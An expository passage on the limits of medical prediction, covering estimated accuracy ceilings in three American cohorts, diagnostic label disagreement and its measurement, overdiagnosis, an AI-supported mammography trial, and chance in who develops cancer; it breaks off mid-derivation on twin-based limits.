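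*Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) shows that this difficulty is general. Testing any one model on new patients gives an upper bound on the floor, because the floor can be no higher than that model's error, give or take sampling error. A lower bound is harder to get because it has to hold for every possible model. The paper proves that if the models considered can fit N patients perfectly, where N is far larger than the square of the sample size n, no method can reliably show that the floor is above zero without assumptions about the data.

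Suppose N people all have different records. A lookup table that lists what will happen to each of them is a model that makes no errors. A sample of n people from this population still looks just like a sample from a population where outcomes are partly chance, unless it contains the same person twice. As in the birthday problem, the probability of such a repeat is at most about n²/2N, which is 1% for 100,000 patients and 500 billion possible people.

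Doctors reasonably assume that patients with similar records have similar risks. Every estimate of the lowest achievable error from ordinary patient data relies on some assumption of this kind, so the estimate is only as good as the model that expresses the assumption.

### An attempt to measure the limit in three cohorts

Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the limit for real medical data in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*. They call the set of recorded variables the "channel", and their ceiling is the best balanced accuracy any model could reach with those variables.

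The best balanced accuracy any model can reach with given measurements is exactly ½(1 + κ), where κ measures how much the records of people with the event differ from those of people without it. It is 0 if the two groups' records have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. In the 1,000-patient example, 60% of the ill and 10% of the healthy are in the high-risk group. The difference is 50 percentage points, so κ is 0.5 and the best balanced accuracy is 0.75.

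Real records take too many values to compare directly like this, so Chowdhury and colleagues rewrite κ using probabilities. They imagine a population in which half the people have the event, and write η for a person's probability in that population. Then

$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}\,|2\eta-1|$$

which is large when most people have probabilities near 0 or 1 and small when most are near one half. Re-weighting the example in this way turns the 10% risk into about 31% and the 60% risk into about 86%, and the formula gives 0.5 again.

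Since η is unknown, the researchers estimate it with a fitted model. They divide the patients into groups, train a model on all but one group, and apply it to the group left out, repeating this until every patient has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on their outcome. They put these predictions into the formula to estimate the ceiling. They also convert the predictions into yes-or-no answers and measure their balanced accuracy. They call the difference between the estimated ceiling and this accuracy the learner gap. A large gap is a reason to improve the model, while a small gap is a reason to look for better measurements.

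Their three cohorts are all American. The first consists of 99,343 hospital stays by people with diabetes, and the task is to predict readmission within 30 days. The second is a telephone survey of 253,680 people, and the task is to identify those with diabetes from their other answers. The third has 10,219 adults who answered questionnaires and had physical measurements and blood tests, and the task is to identify those with high long-term blood sugar without using any sugar test. Gradient boosting achieved the best result in each cohort. This method builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

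| | Readmission | Telephone survey | Blood sugar, all variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated ceiling | 0.6225 | 0.7522 | 0.7623 |
| Achieved by boosting | 0.6223 | 0.7518 | 0.7541 |
| Excess over 0.5 with shuffled outcomes | 0.0147 | 0.0045 | 0.0309 |
| Ceiling from 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training data | 0.610, 0.612, 0.620, 0.623 | 0.748, 0.752, 0.752, 0.752 | 0.746, 0.764, 0.760, 0.762 |

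Models have a reputation for predicting hospital readmission poorly. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the low scores are mostly due to the limits of the data hospitals recorded, because boosting came within 0.0002 of the highest score they estimated was possible with that data.

In the blood-sugar cohort, the estimated ceiling was 0.711 with the questionnaire answers (age, sex, income, smoking and so on) and 0.715 with the body measurements and blood tests, a difference within sampling error. Using both raised it to 0.762, because the two sources contain different information. If they were independent among people with the same blood-sugar status, and followed bell curves, a formula in the same paper would put the joint ceiling at about 0.787. The lower estimate of 0.762 suggests that the sources overlap somewhat, for instance because older people weigh more and have different blood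 results.

For readmission, adding clinical variables to administrative ones changed the best answer for about 30% of hospital stays and raised the estimated ceiling from 0.575 to 0.621. Many of the changes cancelled out, because some answers went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

### What the two checks can rule out

The method's weak point is that η comes from a fitted model. If the model misses a signal in the records, its probabilities stay too close to one half, and the estimated ceiling is too low. Chowdhury and colleagues run two checks for this problem.

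In one check, the researchers shuffle the outcomes among the patients, so that the records can no longer predict anything and the true ceiling is 0.5. An estimate above 0.5 shows that the model is finding patterns in noise and is too confident. The excess was small in the telephone survey and larger in the blood-sugar cohort, which has far fewer people. The researchers discarded an earlier run on the blood-sugar data because its more flexible model was badly overconfident. The check can detect ceilings that are too high but not ones that are too low, because shuffled data contains no signal for a model to miss.

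The other check addresses low ceilings more directly. The researchers refit the model on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the training data. For readmission, the estimate was still rising at the end, so more patients would probably raise it further, and the researchers report that ceiling only as a lower bound. In the telephone survey, the estimate was flat from half the data onwards. This is good evidence that more patients of the same kind would not help this model, but a different kind of model might still do better.

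A small learner gap is also weak evidence that a model is near the ceiling. If a model's re-weighted probabilities are calibrated, the answers it gives with 86% confidence are right 86% of the time, so its achieved accuracy equals its average confidence. The formula for the ceiling also averages the model's confidence, so the two numbers agree however much predictive information the model has missed. In the extreme case, the model that gives everyone a 20% risk gives everyone a probability of one half after re-weighting. Its estimated ceiling and achieved balanced accuracy are both 0.5, so the gap is zero, but the true ceiling is 0.75.

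Something like this happened in the readmission cohort. With probabilities from logistic regression, the estimated ceiling was 0.6055 and the achieved accuracy was 0.6016, so the model appeared to have almost nothing left to gain. Boosting achieved 0.6223 with the same variables, exceeding that ceiling. The ceiling estimated from a neural network was only 0.5673, below even the accuracy of logistic regression. Across four kinds of model, the estimates span a range of 0.055, compared with 0.009 in the telephone survey.

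Chowdhury and colleagues deny that the gap is near zero by construction, pointing out that it was large for some models, such as 0.164 for the neural network in the telephone survey. But that network had an AUROC of 0.818, close to boosting's 0.830, so it ranked people nearly as well. Its errors came from turning the ranking into yes-or-no answers. The example therefore shows that the audit detects badly scaled probabilities or a badly placed cut-off, but not that it detects a missed signal.

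Boosting could miss some signals. Imagine a disease that strikes people who carry exactly one of two common gene variants and spares people who carry both or neither. If half the population carries each variant, independently, then carriers and non-carriers of either one fall ill equally often, so neither variant helps predict the disease by itself, even though the two together predict it perfectly. Decision trees usually grow greedily, choosing at each step the variable that helps most by itself, so they would choose either variant only by chance. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that this is a serious obstacle when there are many variables. With 100 variables, a greedily grown tree trained on as many as seven million people would still be expected to miss at least half the variation. With 25 variables, as in the blood-sugar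 cohort, the theorem guarantees failure only up to about a thousand people, so it is no reason to distrust the result from that cohort.

When more than two variables combine in this way, the difficulty may affect every method. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a case where the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of certain facts are true, and a few of the labels are wrong. Computer scientists believe that the work needed to find the relevant facts grows exponentially with their number. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the information present in data from the information that a given family of models can use. For example, an encrypted hospital record contains everything the original does, but no prediction model could learn anything from it.

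These examples prove that a floor estimated with fitted models can be too high, perhaps by a lot, but they don't make such an overestimate likely in medicine. Diseases are not designed to conceal their causes the way a cipher is designed to conceal a message, and most known risk factors, such as smoking or age, predict disease on their own. The telephone survey, with a few dozen answers from each of a quarter of a million people, is about as favourable a case as a researcher could hope for. Four kinds of model give nearly the same estimate there, so the survey's ceiling of 0.752 is probably close to the truth. The readmission figure is much less secure. Boosting's 0.6223 is solid evidence that the ceiling is at least about that high, but the audit contains very little evidence against a ceiling of 0.65.

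Researchers can also test such estimates by flipping a known share of the labels on purpose, a method that Ushio and colleagues build on. Flipping 10% of the outcomes at random in the 1,000-patient example would raise the Bayes error from 16% to 22.8%, and an estimator whose result does not rise to match must be wrong. But an estimator that always misses the same signal would also pass, so this test has a similar weakness. The choice of formula matters too. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reports a ratio that equals 1 when a model that labels emotions in text has reached its ceiling. For the same error, the ratio ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator.

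### The 104 tasks, and what a ceiling leaves unexplained

Chowdhury and colleagues also collected 104 results from 30 publications, covering more than 18 categories of disease. Many models built on ordinary clinical records had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.88. AUROCs for predicting chronic pain were as low as 0.49, while models that used heart tracings or medical images often scored well above 0.88. Logistic regression typically reached about 0.78 to 0.80, boosting 0.83 to 0.87, and neural networks 0.84 to 0.88.

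A floor on error would make gains shrink as models become more complex. The shrinking gains here are weak evidence for a floor, though, because the results come from different patients, outcomes and measures, and some of the reviews cover the same studies. The researchers call the collection descriptive and don't pool the numbers. Their rule of thumb, which predicts AUROC from the number of patients and the complexity of the model, gave 0.860 for a readmission study that reported 0.667, so something other than sample size or complexity held that study back.

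Even if we knew the correct ceiling on accuracy, we would not know what causes it. If the best possible balanced accuracy for a questionnaire is 0.85, 30% of the answers might be pure noise while the rest separate ill from healthy people perfectly. Or none of the answers might be noise, and the symptoms of ill and healthy people might overlap. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the ceiling alone is compatible with any share of noise from 0 to 30%.

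Asking the same question repeatedly could help distinguish reporting error from true overlap between the outcome groups, for the same reason that averaging blood-pressure readings reduces false diagnoses. Suppose a perfectly accurate report would allow a balanced accuracy of 0.95, but only 30% of the variation in a single report, among people with the same outcome, reflects their true state. Under the researchers' assumption that errors follow a bell curve, one report would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.82 and the average of five about 0.91, while further repeats could never raise it above 0.95. If overlap alone limited accuracy, repeating the question would not raise the limit. This prediction has not been tested in any of the three cohorts. A test would involve asking the same patients the same questions several times and checking whether the estimated maximum accuracy rises as predicted.

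## Diagnosis when there is no certain truth to check against

Researchers define the error floor by comparing a model's answers with recorded outcomes, which they treat as the truth. That is nearly always safe for an outcome like death within a year, but it is riskier for a diagnosis, because a recorded diagnosis is a doctor's conclusion and depends on what the patient said, what the doctor noticed and which code a clerk picked. Whatever researchers accept as the truth is called the reference standard. It may be an autopsy, a biopsy, a scan or the majority opinion of a few specialists, and these do not always agree.

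### From the patient to the training set

Suppose the hospital that treated the breathless 79-year-old woman later uses its records to train a model to recognise heart failure. Her record starts with what she told her doctor. In their survey of how errors get into medical data, Cabitza and colleagues describe how patients exaggerate symptoms or play them down, forget them, misunderstand questions and give the answers they think doctors expect. They cite a comparison of heart patients' own accounts of angina (chest pain from narrowed coronary arteries) with their cardiologists' diagnoses. When patients reported angina every month, the cardiologists' diagnoses matched only 17% of the time. Cardiologists recorded no angina in about a quarter of the patients who had it daily or weekly.

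Next the doctor listens to her heart. A failing heart can make an extra sound, called a gallop rhythm, which doctors first described almost 200 years ago. When researchers compared what doctors heard with a recording of the heart sounds, experienced and inexperienced listeners alike did very poorly, and they agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance. Automated readings can be inconsistent too. When a computer interpreted pairs of electrocardiograms taken one minute apart from the same patient, the two interpretations differed significantly in 4 out of 10 cases.

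Suppose the doctor writes "probable heart failure" in the discharge note. Under American coding guidelines from 2011, the hospital should treat a diagnosis marked "probable", "suspected" or "possible" as certain and "code the condition as if it existed or was established", so the code doesn't record the doctor's doubt. Coders also differ in the codes they pick. In one experiment, three professional coders coded clinical research forms using the same terminology and instructions. All three chose the same core concept 33% of the time, and no two agreed 23% of the time.

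Gaps in the record can also reflect doctors' habits. One model for heart-disease risk treated a missing body mass index as a sign of lower risk, because many doctors don't record it for patients who look healthy. In the training set, the woman's diagnosis of heart failure looks as certain as one that nobody ever doubted.

The researchers who build the model still have to choose a reference standard, and their choice can change who counts as ill. Cabitza and colleagues give the example of carpal tunnel syndrome, in which pressure on a nerve at the wrist impairs the hand. Orthopaedic surgeons often diagnose it by physical examination alone, while neurologists test how well the nerve conducts signals. If the two methods agreed on 80% of patients, a model that reproduced the nerve test perfectly would be 100% accurate by the neurologists' standard and 80% accurate by the surgeons'. Some patients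 who had surgery for the syndrome got no real benefit, possibly because the diagnosis was wrong.

### Measuring disagreement

When two readers classify the same cases, they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. (It is unrelated to the κ in Chowdhury and colleagues' formula for the best balanced accuracy.) If p_o is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, then

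$$\text{kappa}=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 scans, each calls 50 positive, and they agree on 80. If they had tossed coins, they would have agreed on about 50, calling about 25 positive and 25 negative. They agreed on 30 more scans than expected by chance, out of a possible 50 more, so kappa is 0.6.

Now suppose each radiologist calls only 10 of the 100 scans positive, and they never agree on who is ill. They still agree on 80 scans, all negative. But chance alone would give 82% agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is −0.11.

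Correcting for chance can also make good agreement look mediocre. *Towards a New Standard*, a study of a microscope for checking breast tissue during cancer surgery, had two pathologists assess the same images 146 times. They agreed on whether there was a tumour 97.3% of the time and on whether the specimen was suitable 98.6% of the time. Kappa was 0.94 for the tumour but only 0.65 for suitability, because nearly every specimen was suitable and chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement there.

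The agreement rate also limits how accurate the two radiologists can be. One of them is wrong on each of the 20 scans where they disagree, so they make at least 20 mistakes in 200 readings, and their average accuracy is at most 90%. If they err independently and equally often, each is right about 89% of the time. There is no matching lower limit, because two radiologists with the same teacher may both be wrong about many of the other 80 scans.

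Published kappas are often well below 0.94. For diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness, Cabitza and colleagues report kappas of 0.27 to 0.34 among eye-care providers and 0.58 to 0.63 among retina specialists. If half the photographs are positive, a kappa of 0.3 means that two readers agree on 65 out of 100. A well-known neural network for this disease was reported to be highly accurate, but its developers judged it against the majority vote of a panel of ophthalmologists looking at the same photographs. A different type of eye scan might have given different answers. Biopsy is the usual reference standard for skin cancer, but pathologists' kappas for hard-to-classify skin biopsies ranged from 0.31 to 0.80, depending on the question.

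The acceptable level of kappa is a matter of convention. On a scale from the 1970s, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, but its inventors described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff advised relying only on data that score above 0.8 on a related measure, and Cabitza and colleagues are wary of any training set that scores below that.

*Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) is a newer and much larger study of skin biopsies. It included 792 suspected melanomas from eight German university hospitals. Eight expert pathologists, with a median of 34 years' experience, independently sorted the same digital images of the biopsies into invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma (still confined to the top layer of the skin), ordinary moles and everything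 else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. Kappa was 0.70 overall but 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma, where they were unanimous on 10 of 73 lesions. One pathologist diagnosed non-invasive melanoma in 4.7% of the lesions and another in 18.6%.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong at random. A perfect model scores 90%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. A model that is truly right about 95% of patients matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), so it scores 86%. In general, if a model's true accuracy on a yes-or-no question is a, and a share e of the labels is wrong, its score is

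$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e=e+a(1-2e)$$

If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the measured difference between any two models is the real difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels wrong, a real advantage of 5 percentage points appears as 4.

The distortion is much worse for a rare disease. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong. Then 45 of the ill patients are labeled positive, and so are 95 healthy ones. A perfect model flags the 50 who are ill, but judged against these labels it appears to find only 45 of 140 cases. Its measured sensitivity, the share of cases it finds, is 32%.

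Random label errors do less harm in training than in testing. If 10% of labels are flipped, a group of patients with a true risk of 10% will seem to have a risk of 18%, and a group with a true risk of 60% will seem to have a risk of 58%. A model that learns these shifted rates from enough patients still ranks everyone correctly and puts the same patients above 50%. Its probabilities are off, but its yes-or-no answers can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Testing it on more labels of the same kind would not reveal this.

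Consistent labeling mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. If doctors at a hospital record heart failure in almost anyone with swollen ankles, a model trained there will learn to do the same and score well on the hospital's other records, which contain the same mistake. A high enough score can even show that a model is copying errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong and a model matches 97% of all labels, it must be repeating the wrong label in at least 7% of cases.

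### Why the labels are uncertain

Cabitza and colleagues say that it is a conceptual error to treat misclassification only as a defect in the data. In their view, competent observers often simply classify the same thing differently. This is true of only some disagreements. In one of their own examples, three radiologists examined plain abdominal X-rays for leftover fragments of kidney stones. Their reports differed in 52% of cases, and radiologists who reread the same films contradicted themselves 24% of the time. A fragment is either there or it isn't, so a radiologist who gave both answers about the same film was wrong once. Poor measurement caused this disagreement. A sharper image would remove much of it, so the uncertainty is irreducible only if these X-rays are the only evidence available.

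Some of the disagreement about melanoma may be of this kind. The panel of eight experts overturned 14.9% of the local pathologists' diagnoses. At five of the six hospitals with enough cases to compare, the figure was between 17.5% and 19.3%, but at the sixth it was 5.7%. Pathologists there needed a second pathologist to confirm every melanoma, routinely used extra stains on suspicious tissue and often had images of the lesion taken with a special microscope before surgery. With only one such hospital, we can't tell which of these practices helped, or whether its cases were just easier, but we would expect this gap if better measurement reduces error.

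Closer examination will not resolve every disagreement about a diagnosis. Hofmann distinguishes a relative borderline case, where the concept is clear but doctors lack the means to tell whether it applies, from an absolute one, which no investigation could settle. In ductal carcinoma in situ, for example, abnormal cells fill a milk duct in the breast but have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The American National Cancer Institute defines cancer as a disease in which cells divide without control and "can invade nearby tissues". Whether cells that haven't invaded anything count as cancer depends on what "can" means, which cannot be settled by examining them under a microscope. Some specialists have proposed a name without "carcinoma".

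Thresholds raise the same problem. High blood pressure has no natural cut-off, so professionals choose one by weighing the benefits and harms of treating people on either side of it. If they lower it from 140 to 130, a patient at 135 now counts as ill, and a model trained on the old labels is wrong about that patient, whose body hasn't changed. Uncertainty about such boundaries is irreducible in principle, like the doubt about whether a cough every spring is asthma. Hofmann holds that research can reduce ignorance and fill in missing probabilities, but that this kind of indeterminacy calls for clearer concepts. A model builder can often avoid the problem by predicting something more clearly defined, such as the blood pressure itself or a stroke within ten years.

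It is hard to tell an absolute borderline case, which no further information could settle, from a lack of information. In the melanoma study, the experts failed to reach a majority on 33% of invasive melanomas up to a millimetre thick, but on less than 3.5% of thicker ones. Disagreement was concentrated in certain lesions. Of the 792 lesions, 72 lacked a majority, but only one or two would have if all had been equally difficult and the pathologists had erred independently just often enough to be unanimous on 53.5% of them. Either the images of those 72 lesions left out something that would have settled the diagnosis, or nothing could have settled it. Giving the same experts more stains or genetic tests would help to show which, because extra information should settle only relative borderline cases.

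### Findings with an unknown future

A third source of doubt is that doctors increasingly diagnose conditions before they cause any symptoms. A pathologist may be certain that the cells in a milk duct are abnormal and still not know whether they would ever have harmed the woman. Hofmann (2023), in *Temporal uncertainty in disease diagnosis*, calls doubt about whether an early marker will ever lead to illness "development uncertainty" and doubt about how an already diagnosed condition will unfold "progression uncertainty". Hofmann argues that diagnosing people from early markers brings the uncertainty of prognosis into diagnosis, so scientific advances can leave medicine less certain.

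That can be true even though a new measurement never raises the lowest possible error. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people will develop a disease, and a new test is positive in 30 people, of whom 15 will develop it. Before the test, everyone had a risk of 2%. After it, 970 people have a risk of about 0.5% and 30 have a risk of 50%. The average variance has fallen by more than a third. But 30 people now have a worrying result and the greatest possible uncertainty about whether they will develop the disease, so their doctors have more difficult decisions to make than before.

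In cancer screening, this doubt appears as overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death if left untreated. Unlike a patient with a false positive, an overdiagnosed patient does have cancer according to pathology tests, so the label is correct and a model that predicts it is scored as correct. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives estimates of how often this happens that range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending heavily on study design. Allegretto, in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, reports a lower figure from a British study of more than 57,000 women, about 3.7% of the cancers found by screening.

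Researchers can't narrow this range by examining tumours one at a time, because surgeons remove them before anyone can see what they would have done. They have to compare the number of cancers in groups of women with more and less screening, over many years, and the answer applies to the group. For any one woman, the uncertainty is irreducible in practice, at least with today's tests, because resolving it would mean leaving her cancer untreated to see what happened. A future test on the tumour might predict its course, but researchers would have to watch some untreated tumours to develop it.

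### Better standards and the full spread of opinion

Careful evaluation is still possible, and using a panel is one way to reduce individual error. If three radiologists are each right 89% of the time and err independently, their majority is right more than 96% of the time. Haggenmüller and colleagues recommend at least two pathologists, or a virtual panel, for the same reason.

Panels work less well on the cases that most need them, where experts disagree because the image is ambiguous. For the 72 lesions without a majority, Haggenmüller and colleagues let the most experienced pathologist decide. This pathologist, who diagnosed invasive melanoma more often and non-invasive melanoma less often than any other panellist, labelled 37 of the 72 as invasive melanoma. Almost one in five of the invasive melanomas in the published dataset therefore have that label because of one person's casting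 vote. A model trained on these data will partly learn that person's view of where invasive melanoma begins.

When no certain truth is available, following patients over time is often a better way to check a diagnosis than taking a vote among experts. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of more than 250,000 mammograms, counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy had proved it, and as healthy if she remained free of cancer for 24 months. By that standard, the first radiologist to read the mammograms found 63.7% of the cancers, while two radiologists, with a third opinion if they disagreed, found 73.9%. The additional readings raised detection by about ten percentage points without any new measurement of the patient, so that part of the uncertainty was reducible. Follow-up can still misclassify patients, since a woman whose tumour takes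 three years to appear is counted as healthy, and detecting an overdiagnosed cancer, one that would never have harmed her, is counted as a success.

Cabitza and colleagues prefer to keep experts' disagreement in the labels. A common way to clean up labels is to keep only those that a statistically significant majority supports, such as 9 experts out of 12. Cabitza and colleagues ask whether the other 3 are wrong or may have seen something the 9 missed. They propose recording every opinion, along with how confident each expert felt, and letting models answer "undecided". When 9 of 12 experts agree, the label then becomes 0.75 instead of 1, and the model learns to predict how experts would split.

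This is useful because a doctor who sees a predicted split knows to get a second opinion or another test. Several labels for each image also provide the repeated outcomes that Johnson and colleagues need to test whether a model is overlooking distinctions. But a vote share is not a probability of disease. If 9 of 12 experts see a kidney stone in a poor X-ray, the chance that it is there may not be 75%, and only a better test on many such patients could show how often such a majority is right. Where the boundary is vague, however, the split may be the most complete answer there is.

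### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on how much a model can reduce diagnostic uncertainty comes from a trial that used more than readers' opinions as its standard. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to two ways of reading mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program marked suspicious areas and sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Follow-up then identified interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years.

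The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and from an earlier analysis of the same trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues' *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025).

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
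| of which invasive | 270 | 217 |
| of which in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers found | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Screen readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found more cancers with 44% less reading, and specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Both groups read the same kind of mammograms, so the model removed uncertainty that came from how people read the images. The error rate of the two radiologists working without AI had therefore been above the error floor.

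Interval cancers are a stricter test, because nobody's reading of the original image decides whether they appear. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main purpose was to show that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it did, but it left open whether AI support was better.

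Random assignment should have produced two groups with nearly the same number of cancers, but the totals in the table show that doctors found 65 more in the AI group. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about one trial in fifty. Screening with AI found 76 extra cancers, and the fall in interval cancers accounts for only 11 of them. If AI had only found those 11 earlier, the share found at screening would have been 273 of 355, or 76.9%. The rest of the rise to 80.5% comes from cancers with no counterpart in the control group. Some of these would presumably have surfaced at a later screening or after the two years, and others might never have surfaced.

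There is a good case that most of the extra cancers mattered. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, points out that most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues add that 21 more of the invasive cancers belonged to the more aggressive subtypes, and that about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, with no increase in the lowest grade. But a small tumour that hasn't spread may have been caught in time, or it might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that the researchers did not set out to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect of AI-supported reading on both is unknown.

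Measured sensitivity depends on how missed cancers are counted, as in situ cancers show. Radiologists with AI support found 68 of them, about half as many again as the 45 found without it, but Gommers and colleagues saw no gain in sensitivity for this type. An in situ cancer that screening misses seldom causes symptoms within two years, so it is rarely counted as missed. If the interval cancers that were not invasive (7 with AI and 4 without) were all in situ, sensitivity was 68 out of 75 (91%) with AI and 45 out of 49 (92%) without.

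Some cancers will be missed by every reader of these images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 46 women with interval cancers, knowing that the women had cancer. They judged that 17% were misses and that another 22% had shown a significant but minimal sign. In 41%, they saw nothing. An AI model marked the right place in 35% of the cases and the wrong place in 24%.

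Newer software has not yet done much better on interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the same commercial program on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. Its AUROC of 0.928 was almost the same as those of three other systems on Norwegian data, which ranged from 0.921 to 0.928, and the paper suggests that this may be a plateau.

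Similar systems could make the same mistakes, so their agreement is only modest evidence that they are near the lowest error rate possible from a mammogram. The 41% of interval cancers that left no visible trace are stronger evidence, though a model might detect patterns that radiologists can't. Some of those tumours may have been too small to see when the mammogram was taken, or may not have existed yet. Finding them sooner would require a different kind of examination or more frequent screening, and either would also find more cancers whose progression nobody can predict.

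## Chance in who falls ill

A mammogram cannot show a tumour that has not started to grow. If random events in the body determine whether one starts, nobody could have predicted it on the day of the scan with any image or model. Studies of patients cannot disprove the determinist view that every such event has a cause, but they can show how much outcomes differ between two people, or two organs, that start out almost exactly alike.

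### Where luck could get in

The way chance affects who falls ill is clearest in cancer. A cell in the lining of the lung probably needs several lasting changes before it can multiply without limit, and they must all happen in the same cell. The epidemiologist Richard Peto illustrated the role of chance in a 1977 letter to *New Scientist*, reprinted in *Chance, choice and cause in cancer aetiology* (Davey Smith, Relton and Brennan, 2016). He imagined two brothers with about the same number of once-changed cells scattered through their lungs. One brother gets cancer because a second change hits one of those cells, while the other does not because the change hits a neighbouring cell instead.

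Suppose each brother has a million vulnerable cells, 1,000 of which carry the first change, and the second change strikes 100 cells at random. On average, 0.1 of those strikes lands on a cell that already has the first change, so each brother has a risk of about 10%. In roughly one in six such pairs, exactly one brother gets cancer. A doctor who could count every cell with the first change in both men would still have to estimate each man's risk at about 10%.

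If nothing determines where the second change will occur, this uncertainty is irreducible in principle until the change happens. After that, the brothers differ in a particular cell, and once that cell has multiplied, a scan or blood test might detect the difference. Chance can therefore make a forecast at age 40 wrong without affecting a test at age 60.

Chance also plays a part in autoimmune disease and infection. The body builds the receptors of its immune cells by shuffling gene segments, largely at random, so identical twins end up with different sets, and perhaps only one twin has a cell that will attack her own nerves. Whether someone catches an infection can depend on who sat next to them on a bus. Davey Smith (2011), in *Epidemiology, epigenetics and the ‘Gloomy Prospect’*, discusses Winnie Langley, who smoked for 93 years without getting lung cancer. She may have had resilient genes.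 Or the postman may have called at a particular minute, when opening the door let in a gust of wind that made her cough and dislodge a cell that was on its way to becoming a tumour. The postman's timing and the wind had causes, so they were not random in the physicist's sense, but nobody could have recorded all those causes, which makes this kind of luck irreducible in practice.

Small differences can also grow as a body develops. In 1920 the geneticist Sewall Wright studied why guinea pigs from the same litter had different patterns of coloured and white fur. In an inbred strain with almost no genetic differences, factors that littermates did not share accounted for 89% of the variation. Wright and a student later graded the coats independently and found that grading errors explained little of the variation. Davey Smith also cites genetically identical crayfish that grew up visibly different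 in tightly controlled tanks, and laboratory rats that remained almost as variable as wild ones after decades of breeding and standardised care.

These animals are good evidence that most of the variation can remain even when researchers hold genes and surroundings nearly constant. They are weaker evidence of true randomness, because a deterministic process could magnify differences too small for anyone to notice.

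### The other breast

Davey Smith (2019), in *Post–Modern Epidemiology*, compares paired organs in the same person. When a woman gets cancer in one breast, her other breast has the same inherited genes and has been exposed to nearly the same diet, hormones, alcohol and radiation. Davey Smith reports that the risk of a new cancer in the second breast is nevertheless little higher than the risk in the general population, and that the same is true of kidneys. If the shared factors determined who gets cancer, women with cancer in one breast would usually get it in both.

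A woman who has had breast cancer is roughly half as likely to develop a second one as her healthy identical twin is to develop a first. Since the twin has two breasts at risk and the patient has one, the risk per breast is about the same. Two breasts that have shared a body for fifty years therefore seem no more alike in risk than breasts in two women who share only their genes and upbringing.

"Little higher" seems to understate the risk, though. *The Predictive Capacity of Personal Genome Sequencing* (Roberts, Vogelstein and colleagues, 2012) collected counts of identical twins from national registries, including 8,437 pairs of women. In 42 pairs both twins had breast cancer, and in 505 only one did. A woman whose twin was affected therefore had a risk of 84/589, or about 14%, compared with 3.5% for all the women. That is about 7% per breast, twice the risk of an average woman with two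 breasts and four times the risk of an average single breast. The 2016 paper by Davey Smith and colleagues describes the risk as raised but "not dramatically elevated", which fits the twin counts better.

Treatment for the first cancer can also protect the other breast, and some women die before a second cancer can appear, so the comparison makes the outcome look somewhat more random than it is. Even so, by these rough figures, more than nine in ten of the remaining breasts stayed free of cancer during the registries' follow-up.

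Paired organs reveal a limit of models that use only facts about the whole person. A woman's genome, age and drinking are the same for both breasts, so they can't predict which one will develop a tumour. A measurement of the breast itself might, since tissue can differ between the two sides. The evidence therefore supports the view that the uncertainty is irreducible given the measurements epidemiologists usually make, though examining the tissue more closely might reduce it.

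### A limit from identical twins

Twin counts can also give a number for how much a model could ever explain. Let s be everything identical twins share, such as genes, womb, year of birth and childhood home. Let r be the true rate of a disease among people with the same s. The average of r over the population is K, the share of people who get the disease.

Both twins in a pair have the same r. If nothing else links their outcomes, the chance that both fall ill is r², and across all pairs it averages E[r²]. Let C be the chance that an affected person's identical twin is affected too. Then C is the chance that both are ill divided by the chance that one particular twin is:

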